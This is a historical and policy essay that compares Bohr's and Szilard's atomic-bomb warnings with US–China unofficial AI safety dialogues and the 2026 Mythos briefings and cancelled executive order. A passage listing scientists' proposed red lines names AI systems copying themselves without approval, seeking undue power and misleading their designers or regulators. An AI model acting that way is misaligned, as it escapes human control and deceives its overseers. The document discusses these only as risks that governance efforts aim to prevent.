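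Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men argued for action in Washington. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and the full industrial effort began on 6 December, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that British conviction had helped turn "a series of committees" into a major enterprise.

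The researcher Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion in a study that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published and summarised. She found that the Uranium Committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The letter did bring the subject to Roosevelt's attention, and nobody can know whether he would have approved the larger programme as readily without it. But the warning also led to the creation of the weak committee in which the more useful British report stalled.

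### The race against Germany

Hitler decided against an atomic programme in June 1942 for practical reasons, according to the timeline in *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken beliefs about arms races. The United States therefore spent nearly all of its bomb budget after Germany, the rival it feared, had dropped out. Ord adds that German scientists probably never considered a fast-neutron bomb.

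Direct contact with the other side had not helped. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941 and spoke vaguely about atomic weapons. In a draft letter, *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, Bohr recalled his "firm impression" that Germany was doing everything it could to build an atomic bomb. Even if that impression was accurate in 1941, it was badly out of date within a year.

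The Einstein letter, often cited to show that a warning about a rival can start a race, is weaker evidence for this than it looks. According to MIRI's summary, Joliot-Curie's published work led several governments to start nuclear research. Einstein's private warning brought in $6,000 of funding. Fear of Germany gave the Americans a motive, but they committed to building a bomb only after an ally had shown them how one could work.

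The warning was also reasonable in 1939, when Germany did have a project. News that the danger had passed was much harder to deliver than the warning, because a country at war could hardly have told its enemies that it had given up on the bomb, and they would have been foolish to believe it.

### Bohr's argument

Bohr escaped from Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British scientists working on the American project. He was soon thinking about what would happen after the war. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long passages from the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944.

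He began by warning that the lead might disappear quickly. The project was huge, but it had taken less effort than people might have expected, and researchers kept finding easier ways to make the materials, so other industrial nations would follow. Without an agreement on control, he wrote, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

To rule out secret bomb-making, countries would have to open their research, industry and military preparations to one another. They would be unlikely to agree without a guarantee of common security. Bohr wanted the leading side to raise the matter first, while the Soviet Union was still an ally and the bomb was unfinished. In a second memorandum in March 1945, he warned that a later approach might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept.

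Bohr also considered the problem of cheap talk, and argued that governments could judge one another's sincerity only once they began to discuss what each would concede. In the first conversation, each government could say what it would do if physics already widely known in outline led to something that called for exceptional measures, without revealing how to build a bomb. Scientists who had known one another before the war might make "preliminary and non-committal contact", much as Track 2 participants do now.

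### Two meetings

Oppenheimer described Bohr's campaign in a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) published in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Early in 1944 Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt, told the president about Bohr's ideas and found him interested. In London, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of British atomic work, supported Bohr. Bohr also received a letter there from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa inviting him to Russia. He took it as a sign of Soviet interest in nuclear research and sent a friendly but cautious reply.

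Bohr met Churchill in May. By Oppenheimer's account, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had not prepared the prime minister, and Bohr had little chance to speak. Bohr's son Aage recalled that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys", according to johnw's newsletter article *the thinkability of nuclear weapons*.

A few days later Bohr tried to repair the damage. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) said he feared that he had given the wrong impression, and that he had never meant to comment on how the two leaders ran their joint project. He also passed on a message from Roosevelt, which had reached him through Frankfurter, a judge. It said that Roosevelt saw "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities" in the bomb and hoped to work out with Churchill how to handle it.

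The meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August seemed to go better. It lasted an hour and a half, and Roosevelt told Bohr not to be discouraged by Churchill. Bohr left full of hope. Four weeks later Roosevelt discussed him with Cherwell and Vannevar Bush, who headed America's wartime research office. Bush recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that the president had seen Bohr "for a short time" and was "very much disturbed in regard to security".

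Bohr had mistaken Roosevelt's polite hearing for agreement. Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement face to face and raising his objections afterwards, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of early nuclear diplomacy for people who work on AI governance.

### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

By then Roosevelt and Churchill had already decided. They met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and on 18 or 19 September initialled an aide-mémoire, a short record of their agreement. The American government's edition, printed with Churchill's note *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, omits the last of the aide-mémoire's three points, but the Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) includes all three. "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for atomic work.

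1. The leaders rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" with a view to international control. When a bomb was ready, they might "after mature consideration" use it against Japan.
2. Britain and the United States would go on working together after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes.
3. Officials would look into Bohr's activities and make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

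The first point answered a proposal Bohr had not made. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak to Stalin, and thought the world should hear about the bomb only after the powers had agreed. Bush's memo shows that he also misunderstood the plan. He believed Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany and a peace maintained by the British and Americans, but the plan's purpose was to bring in the Soviet Union.

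Bush and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr. The Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) records that the next day Bush and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed he was unlikely to be indiscreet. The British cleared him, but he never spoke to Roosevelt again.

The two leaders kept their agreement so private that when Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

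### What the Soviet Union already knew

Ord describes Soviet spying on the American and British programmes as a "dramatic success". One of the spies was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* quotes a letter that the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, arguing against colleagues who thought the uranium problem too good to be solvable. By 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

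Telling Stalin that the project existed would therefore have revealed less than Churchill feared and meant less to Stalin than Bohr hoped. The spies could describe the work, but not whether Stalin's allies would ever share control of it, and he could draw his own conclusions from the allies' silence.

In June 1945 an American advisory committee agreed that the government should talk to its allies before using the bomb. But at the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman only mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin. He approached Stalin without his own interpreter to keep the conversation casual. Stalin wished him luck, by Truman's account, and neither man raised the question of control.

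### Could Bohr's plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that even well-run talks could have produced international control in 1945 or 1946. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. Control also had to come in stages, and each stage would have given one side an advantage. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States disclosed nothing comparable. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb because they thought it necessary for defending Europe. Bohr had not said how inspections would work, in what order countries would make concessions, or what would happen to existing weapons.

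That verdict rests mostly on American history, because historians have written less about the Soviet side. It also concerns talks held after Hiroshima, whereas Bohr argued that talks had to start earlier. Oppenheimer knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope", but he noted that Bohr meant the approach itself to change the situation. The plan would probably have failed, but a first conversation would have risked little because Soviet spies were already inside the project.

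### Standing and allies

Bohr had considerable standing and many allies, including a British minister and Supreme Court Justice Frankfurter, and he met with President Roosevelt for an hour and a half. He failed because his American friends had no authority over atomic policy. Frankfurter's help even counted against him, because Roosevelt wanted to know how a judge had heard about the project.

Bush and his colleague James Conant, who did have authority, agreed with much of what Bohr said. In September 1944 they advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years, and they proposed international inspections and free exchange of scientific information. Bush also thought that too close a partnership with Britain could damage relations with Russia, but he did not tell Roosevelt this on 22 September because Cherwell was in the room. Roosevelt was asking whether Bohr was a security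 risk, and the adviser best placed to explain Bohr's idea had misunderstood it.

### How AI companies differ

Neither Szilard nor Bohr could build or withhold a bomb. A frontier AI developer owns its models, so it can support a warning by delaying a release at its own expense, without asking the president. But it also earns money from the technology, which gives officials more reason to doubt its warnings. Szilard had patented the chain reaction in 1934, but he had no product whose sales depended on what Roosevelt did.

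The companies also compete. Roosevelt had a single programme and could ask the man who oversaw its research whether Bohr was reliable. A president today can compare what several companies tell him, but any of them may use a private meeting to hold back a rival. If one company shows restraint, the others are still free to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe expect the private sector to keep advancing AI whatever governments do.

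Bohr expected control of the bomb to be practical because making its materials took such unusual effort. Enriching uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and a state would struggle to hide plants on that scale. Zaidi and Dafoe think controls on AI would be harder to verify, and its supply chain harder to control without disrupting ordinary industry. They add that more nuclear weapons bring a state little advantage once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

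The size of the lead also matters. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one, long enough for a patient negotiation. The American lead over China in AI is a matter of months. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that today's great powers know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1944, and that their interests are less directly opposed.

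## Unofficial talks between American laboratories and Chinese experts since 2023

Staff from three North American AI companies met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The meetings were not public until the Financial Times reported them on 11 January 2024. Bohr had suggested a roughly similar role for scientists from rival powers, who could make the first, non-committal contact about the atomic bomb.

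### The Geneva meetings

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened both meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the newspaper he wanted to bring together "key US and Chinese actors working on AI" (quoted in Cohen, 2024, *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere sent scientists and policy experts. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University in Beijing and other state-backed institutions.

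ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu reportedly did not take part, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024). Google DeepMind received a briefing about the talks but did not join them. The American developers were talking mostly to academics, not to their main Chinese competitors. In the assurance game, a promise to slow down works only if it comes from whoever decides whether to slow down. Someone from Anthropic could explain how the company tests a model, but a Tsinghua professor could not promise that Baidu would do the same.

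The participants discussed the risks of AI, including misinformation and threats to social cohesion, and how to encourage investment in safety research. They also considered technical cooperation and policy proposals. Some of these discussions reportedly fed into the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July and Britain's AI summit in November, but the published accounts do not identify any proposal that reached either meeting. One participant argued that international standards were impossible without agreement among "this set of actors", and that others would follow more easily once these actors agreed. A negotiator expected further talks on how to make AI systems respect each society's laws and values.

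Accounts of the talks differ on what governments did. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that the organisers briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. Cohen says only that the White House was aware of the planning, while Firstpost says all three governments gave support. The weaker versions are safer to rely on, because an official who hears about a meeting without objecting has not endorsed it. All three accounts trace back to one unnamed negotiator. The Chinese embassy in London expressed only general support for discussing AI governance.

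OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment, and DailyAI concluded that "we ultimately know little of the outcome". It is reasonably certain that the meetings happened, but it is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic did anything differently afterwards.

### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

A longer-running Track 2 series is much better documented publicly. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have discussed AI and national security since October 2019, and had met 14 times by February 2026. They have mainly discussed military AI, such as autonomous weapons, rather than the race between commercial laboratories.

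Several participants in the dialogue explained their methods in a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. The idea for it came out of a session on AI governance at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Brookings then approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalled that trust was low, talk of an arms race was common in both capitals, and the two governments had hardly any contact on the subject.

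The organisers choose people who know the field and can reach officials. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. The membership stays fairly constant, so people get to know one another. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said that China has a pool of nearly 30 experts who contribute but do not always attend. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, so those companies have an indirect link to the people in the dialogue.

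According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have paid for the meetings, which take place in neutral countries. The participants agreed at the start to keep quiet about the dialogue, and published nothing about it for the first few years. Meserole thought this let them talk under less pressure. He also gave much credit to dinners and side conversations, which helped the group keep going when it moved to video calls during the pandemic.

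Before the early rounds, each side circulated memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole considered the memos on how AI systems fail the most useful. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand how unreliable AI can be and will deploy it carelessly, the Americans have an excuse to drop their own safeguards to keep up. A Chinese memo that describes the same failures weakens that excuse, but it proves only that some Chinese experts understand the danger, and the Chinese army may still deploy the system.

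Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the dialogue. The first were simple hypotheticals. Once the group could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an AI error from escalating into a war. Schneider wrote accidents that either country could have caused, so players did not have to defend their own government. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices what each feared most.

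The participants also kept finding that they used the same words differently, so they began to write glossaries. The two teams publish parallel glossaries, although China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the result "a shared glossary". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains only the American definitions, none of them official, and links to the Chinese versions. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". It defines existential risk partly as the risk of permanent harm to at least 20% of the world's population, whereas many AI researchers use the phrase for human extinction. Two officials could easily agree to prevent "existential risk" while having very different events in mind.

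The work is slow. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Xiao found it encouraging that the five official nuclear powers needed ten years to produce their own glossary of nuclear terms.

### From the room to officials

Another series of American–Chinese talks shows how an idea raised at an unofficial meeting can reach a ministry. The participants met in Thailand in May 2024, and two of the Americans described their preparations in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, and a former senior official who asked not to be named.

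In one of their exercises, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from one imaginary country to kill a pilot from another. The players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the two countries had already worked extensively on safety standards and openness about testing. According to the unnamed official, this persuaded the Chinese participants that broad principles would not be enough. The group moved on to standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents, including how one country could trust another to keep a faulty weapon out of service until it was repaired.

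Before flying to Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials and arranged to meet them again afterwards. The unnamed participant said former officials can also "just go talk to our old colleagues and basically debrief over a beer". The participant hoped the Chinese did the same, but the Americans cannot see what the Chinese participants report or whether anyone important reads it.

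### What the talks achieved

The strongest claim for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue concerns nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2024, Brookings said the group agreed that people, not AI, must make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the decision, and Kahl later said the group was proud of it.

The dates are consistent with the dialogue having caused the agreement, but they don't establish that it did. The United States had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* notes that the two governments also discussed nuclear command and control themselves in 2024. The unofficial talks may have mattered more in Beijing, where they could have shown officials that the subject was safe to raise, but the public record doesn't establish whether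 they did.

The unnamed American in DefenseScoop similarly argued that without Track 2, AI probably would not have been among the seven results the two leaders announced at their November 2023 summit, because officials needed time to get comfortable with such a complicated subject. That is plausible, but it comes from someone who had spent years on the project.

The glossaries and some joint writing are easier to confirm. Members of both delegations wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. But the preparation did not carry over well into official talks. Brookings published a list of suitable topics a few weeks before the first government meeting in May 2024. Ryan Hass of Brookings later called that meeting "shambolic" in the institution's *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Xiao believes the dialogue met its original aims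 of building understanding and trust among the experts, but accepts that political tension limited its progress.

The talks have probably taught each side something about the other's view of the race. Hass's impression in 2025 was that the Chinese participants were more sceptical than the Americans about when artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people across most kinds of thinking) would arrive, or whether it would. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such doubt makes a pause more attractive. An American official who heard about these doubts would have some reason to question whether China was racing towards superintelligence, though a few scholars can't speak for the Chinese leadership or the founder of DeepSeek.

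### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began with computer scientists, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua talks mostly bring together security experts. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) describes the first meeting, held in October 2023, the same month as the second Geneva meeting. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, ran the event with Russell's research centre and Britain's Ditchley Foundation.

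These scientists have published their conclusions, so outsiders can at least see what they agreed. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
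- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

At a third meeting, in Venice that September, the scientists discussed enforcement. They wanted countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, developers to show that their systems were safe, and researchers to work on verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out similar ideas in more detail. It argues that tests give only a rough understanding of a model, so developers should also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the chance of harm is low. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best, but someone independent still has to judge the argument.

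Separately, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, Yao and other Chinese scientists joined Western academics in November 2023 in a statement calling for compulsory registration of advanced AI systems and for 30% of research budgets to go to safety. The 30% figure is more useful than a general promise to take safety seriously because a company could say publicly whether it spends that much. But a company could easily inflate its share by counting research that makes a model both safer and more capable.

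People from AI developers have also joined the scientists' dialogues. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, as participants, though they may not have attended the same meeting. Both companies therefore have someone who has heard the arguments directly, but neither man's signature on a statement would bind his employer.

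### Laboratories in later talks

American laboratory staff also met Chinese scientists publicly. In December 2023 representatives of Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, joined a session at a forum organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that chaired the session. Tencent and Baidu, two of the Chinese companies missing from Geneva, have worked with American rivals on narrower problems, where companies can agree without giving up any of their lead. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reports that the two joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in drawing up security standards for language models, covering dangers such as data leaks and tampering.

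It is much harder to establish whether the laboratories took part in private talks in 2025 and 2026. Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, by ChinaTalk's account, but organisers rarely announce who attends. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes four days of off-the-record talks on topics including semiconductors, held in Beijing in October 2025 among former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry. Participants at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 also discussed AI, but those named in MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) were Chinese government bodies, think tanks and the Asia Society, an American non-profit.

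The Brookings–Tsinghua group has moved closer to the laboratories' concerns. More than 30 people met in Dubai in November 2025 to sort AI risks into tiers and work through scenarios on non-state groups and on AI that behaves inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that over 40 met in Munich in February 2026 and discussed how to prevent loss of control through alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These questions concern how companies train their models, but neither announcement mentions a company.

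### The case for unofficial talks

David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, argues that Track 2 talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". A minister who proposes joint accident investigations may look weak at home or reveal a fear about his own weapons. If a retired general proposes them and the other side reacts badly, the minister loses nothing. Edelman adds that officials rarely have time to discuss a single problem for a hundred hours.

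Unofficial contact can also continue during a dispute between governments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, complains that the two countries went more than two years without official AI talks after May 2024. Her group met at least three times in 2025 and early 2026. Edelman attributes this to both governments' fear of starting a war by accident, even though they don't trust each other. Xiao concedes that talks get harder whenever Washington announces new sanctions.

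The contact might matter most in an emergency. Xiao warns in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that governments may increasingly mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack. People who have rehearsed such a failure together would at least know what questions to ask, though they would still need an official willing to talk to them.

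### The case against, and the replies

The participants have no authority to sign a treaty, halt a training run or order an army to keep a weapon in storage. Edelman accepts this, and says that Track 2 should offer better ideas, since it can never offer better access. But those ideas still have to reach someone who can act on them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies or groups of bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or talks with rivals. China has a similar problem, with its own long list of agencies. A retired official can therefore brief a former colleague informally and still miss the person who will decide.

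Critics also worry about leaks. The unnamed American quoted in DefenseScoop assumed that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans. "That's okay," the person said, because the Americans wanted to get information across and an intelligence report would deliver it faster. That reasoning applies to messages about American intentions, but not to details of how a company trains its models.

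Choosing topics carefully reduces the risk. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends discussing safety methods that do little to make AI more capable, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally and discouraging it from seeking excessive influence. It also suggests sharing technical details of some tests for dangerous abilities, which seems riskier because a test that brings out a hidden ability can show a rival how to use it. Even so, seminars are probably a minor source of leaks compared with distillation.

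The objection that Chinese participants answer to the state is largely correct. In a 2026 essay, Xiao writes that China has repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue, and she asks Washington to change its mindset without asking the same of Beijing. An American reader can't tell how much of this is her own view. Defenders of the talks can reply that people close to the government make better messengers than independent critics would, because officials are more likely to listen to them. Scripted statements can also be informative if they change from year to year. But a Chinese scholar's private reassurance is not independent evidence of what Beijing will do.

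Talks can become a substitute for action. A developer can send two employees to talks in Geneva, tell a minister that it is working with China on safety, and still train its next model at full speed. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the Brookings dialogue, sees a warning in cybersecurity, where diplomats spent years on rules of responsible conduct, but nobody could verify compliance and countries accused one another of breaking them. He hopes that AI safety will go better because it is more technical and nobody wants to lose control of AI.

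No public evidence suggests that the Geneva meetings delayed a law or a safety measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in the same month as the first meeting. But the published results of these dialogues are mostly definitions and principles, and none commits a laboratory to slow down. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the American government to work closely with frontier developers when it prepares for talks with China, because developers know their products best, while staying alert to their commercial interests. Officials who can make commitments would then have the companies' knowledge, which neither the Geneva meetings nor the scholars' dialogues could give them.

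## The Mythos briefings and the cancelled executive order, April to May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic warned senior American officials about one of its models while it was fighting the same government in court. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and in August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. In September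 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different rule. That ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

### Who heard about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It withheld the model from general release because Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than human experts. It gave access to a select group, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Cyber Daily reports that 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched.

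Before this limited release, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on how Mythos could help both attackers and defenders, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. The briefings included staff from CAISI and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. These details come from an unnamed company official, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly confirmed that the company had talked to the administration about Mythos and said it would do the same for its next models.

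On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders in Washington. They urged the banks to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Governments could check this warning much more easily than Roosevelt could check Szilard's evidence about German uranium. UK AISI tested Mythos and called it a "step up" over earlier models. Some people in the industry still suspected the warning was marketing, because a company can benefit from being known for building models too powerful to sell. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, was one of Anthropic's sharpest critics. He asked whether the warning was part of a "Chicken Little routine" but judged it "more on the real side", according to AP's *White House chief of staff meets with Anthropic CEO*.

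Clark predicted that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that Chinese models with the same abilities would be free to download a year to a year and a half after that. An official could take this warning as a reason to test American models before release, or as a reason to hurry while the United States was ahead. Sacks gave a shorter estimate in May, saying that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. He concluded that the country should strengthen its defences and that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", as quoted in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

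### The meeting of 17 April

Anthropic's Dario Amodei met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent on 17 April. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that there had been so many complaints about the dispute that it "got elevated to Susie to hear Dario out". At the time, the Treasury was seeking access to Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, and the White House budget office was preparing safeguards so that other agencies could use it. A source close to the negotiations told Axios that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without the model.

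The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". It said the two sides had discussed collaboration, "shared approaches and protocols" for the challenges of scaling up AI, and the balance between innovation and safety. It also promised similar discussions with other leading AI companies, according to Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*. Anthropic named cybersecurity, America's lead in the AI race, and AI safety as shared priorities.

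These accounts are compatible, but they list topics of discussion and no decisions. When asked that day whether Anthropic had been at the White House, Trump said he had "no idea". If that was true, he was relying on Wiles and Bessent to pass on Amodei's case. The talks helped Anthropic in court. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Lin later cited the government's continuing interest in Mythos as inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

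### From warning to draft order

The executive order grew partly out of efforts to get around the Pentagon dispute. By late April the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, and other agencies were pressing for access. White House staff were drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt it despite the supply chain designation, and held "table reads" of possible wording with companies. A source in a later Axios *Scoop* (2026) called this a way to "save face and bring em back in".

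Around the same time, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's office began meeting AI companies, separately and together. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the wording of an order and said what they would not accept. The office's lawyer asked the companies' representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to an unnamed source in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026).

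The same source said the order did not go through the usual review by government agencies. But *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating its language. Both accounts could be true if the negotiations were informal. In that case, there may have been no agreed deadline for objections and no guarantee that the drafters could answer them before the president decided.

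Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the leaked draft in full. Much of it concerned the government's own defences, including a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The section on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to:

- create a classified test of hacking ability, with the director of the NSA deciding which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models";
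- design a voluntary scheme that would let developers ask whether a model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 90 days;
- let developers and the government jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

The draft ruled out any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It gave no agency the power to stop a release after a bad test.

In the published text, the 90 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as most news reports said. A developer that used the full 90 days and then gave its partners a month of early access would keep the model from the public for about four months rather than three. Developers could, however, agree to a shorter review or skip the scheme altogether.

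### Divisions in government and industry

Administration officials had been arguing publicly about testing AI systems. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future systems might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", referring to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines before they go on sale. Wiles and Sacks objected, and Hassett said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy.

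Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too. CAISI published details of new testing agreements with AI companies, but its staff were then told, without explanation, to take the page down. Cairncross thought that Bessent's Treasury had become too involved, and the clash between the two officials had deepened by June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

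Two unnamed senior officials described three camps in the White House. Sacks wanted light regulation to help American companies compete with China. Hegseth and his deputy, Emil Michael, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared China would get hold of them. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government an early look at their models. So Hegseth, who had blacklisted Anthropic over its restrictions on military use, favoured stricter controls than the officials who were trying to repair relations with the company.

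OpenAI and Anthropic supported voluntary review, according to Kahn. Both were already limiting who could use their strongest hacking models, so the order would have encouraged competitors to accept similar delays. An unnamed White House official claimed that all the companies had promised to comply. Even so, industry officials lobbied to cut the 90 days to 14. Some also worried that sharing a model with the US government might stop them from giving it to allied governments for their own tests.

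### What happened on 20 and 21 May

Earlier that week, Cairncross and two other officials briefed Sacks on the order. Sacks told them he could live with it but wanted a shorter review period, according to the Washington Post report reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026). *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reported that companies began receiving details on Tuesday night, 19 May. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon.

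Politico gives Sacks the main role in the cancellation. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, report that he began to object on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", in the words of an unnamed White House official. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

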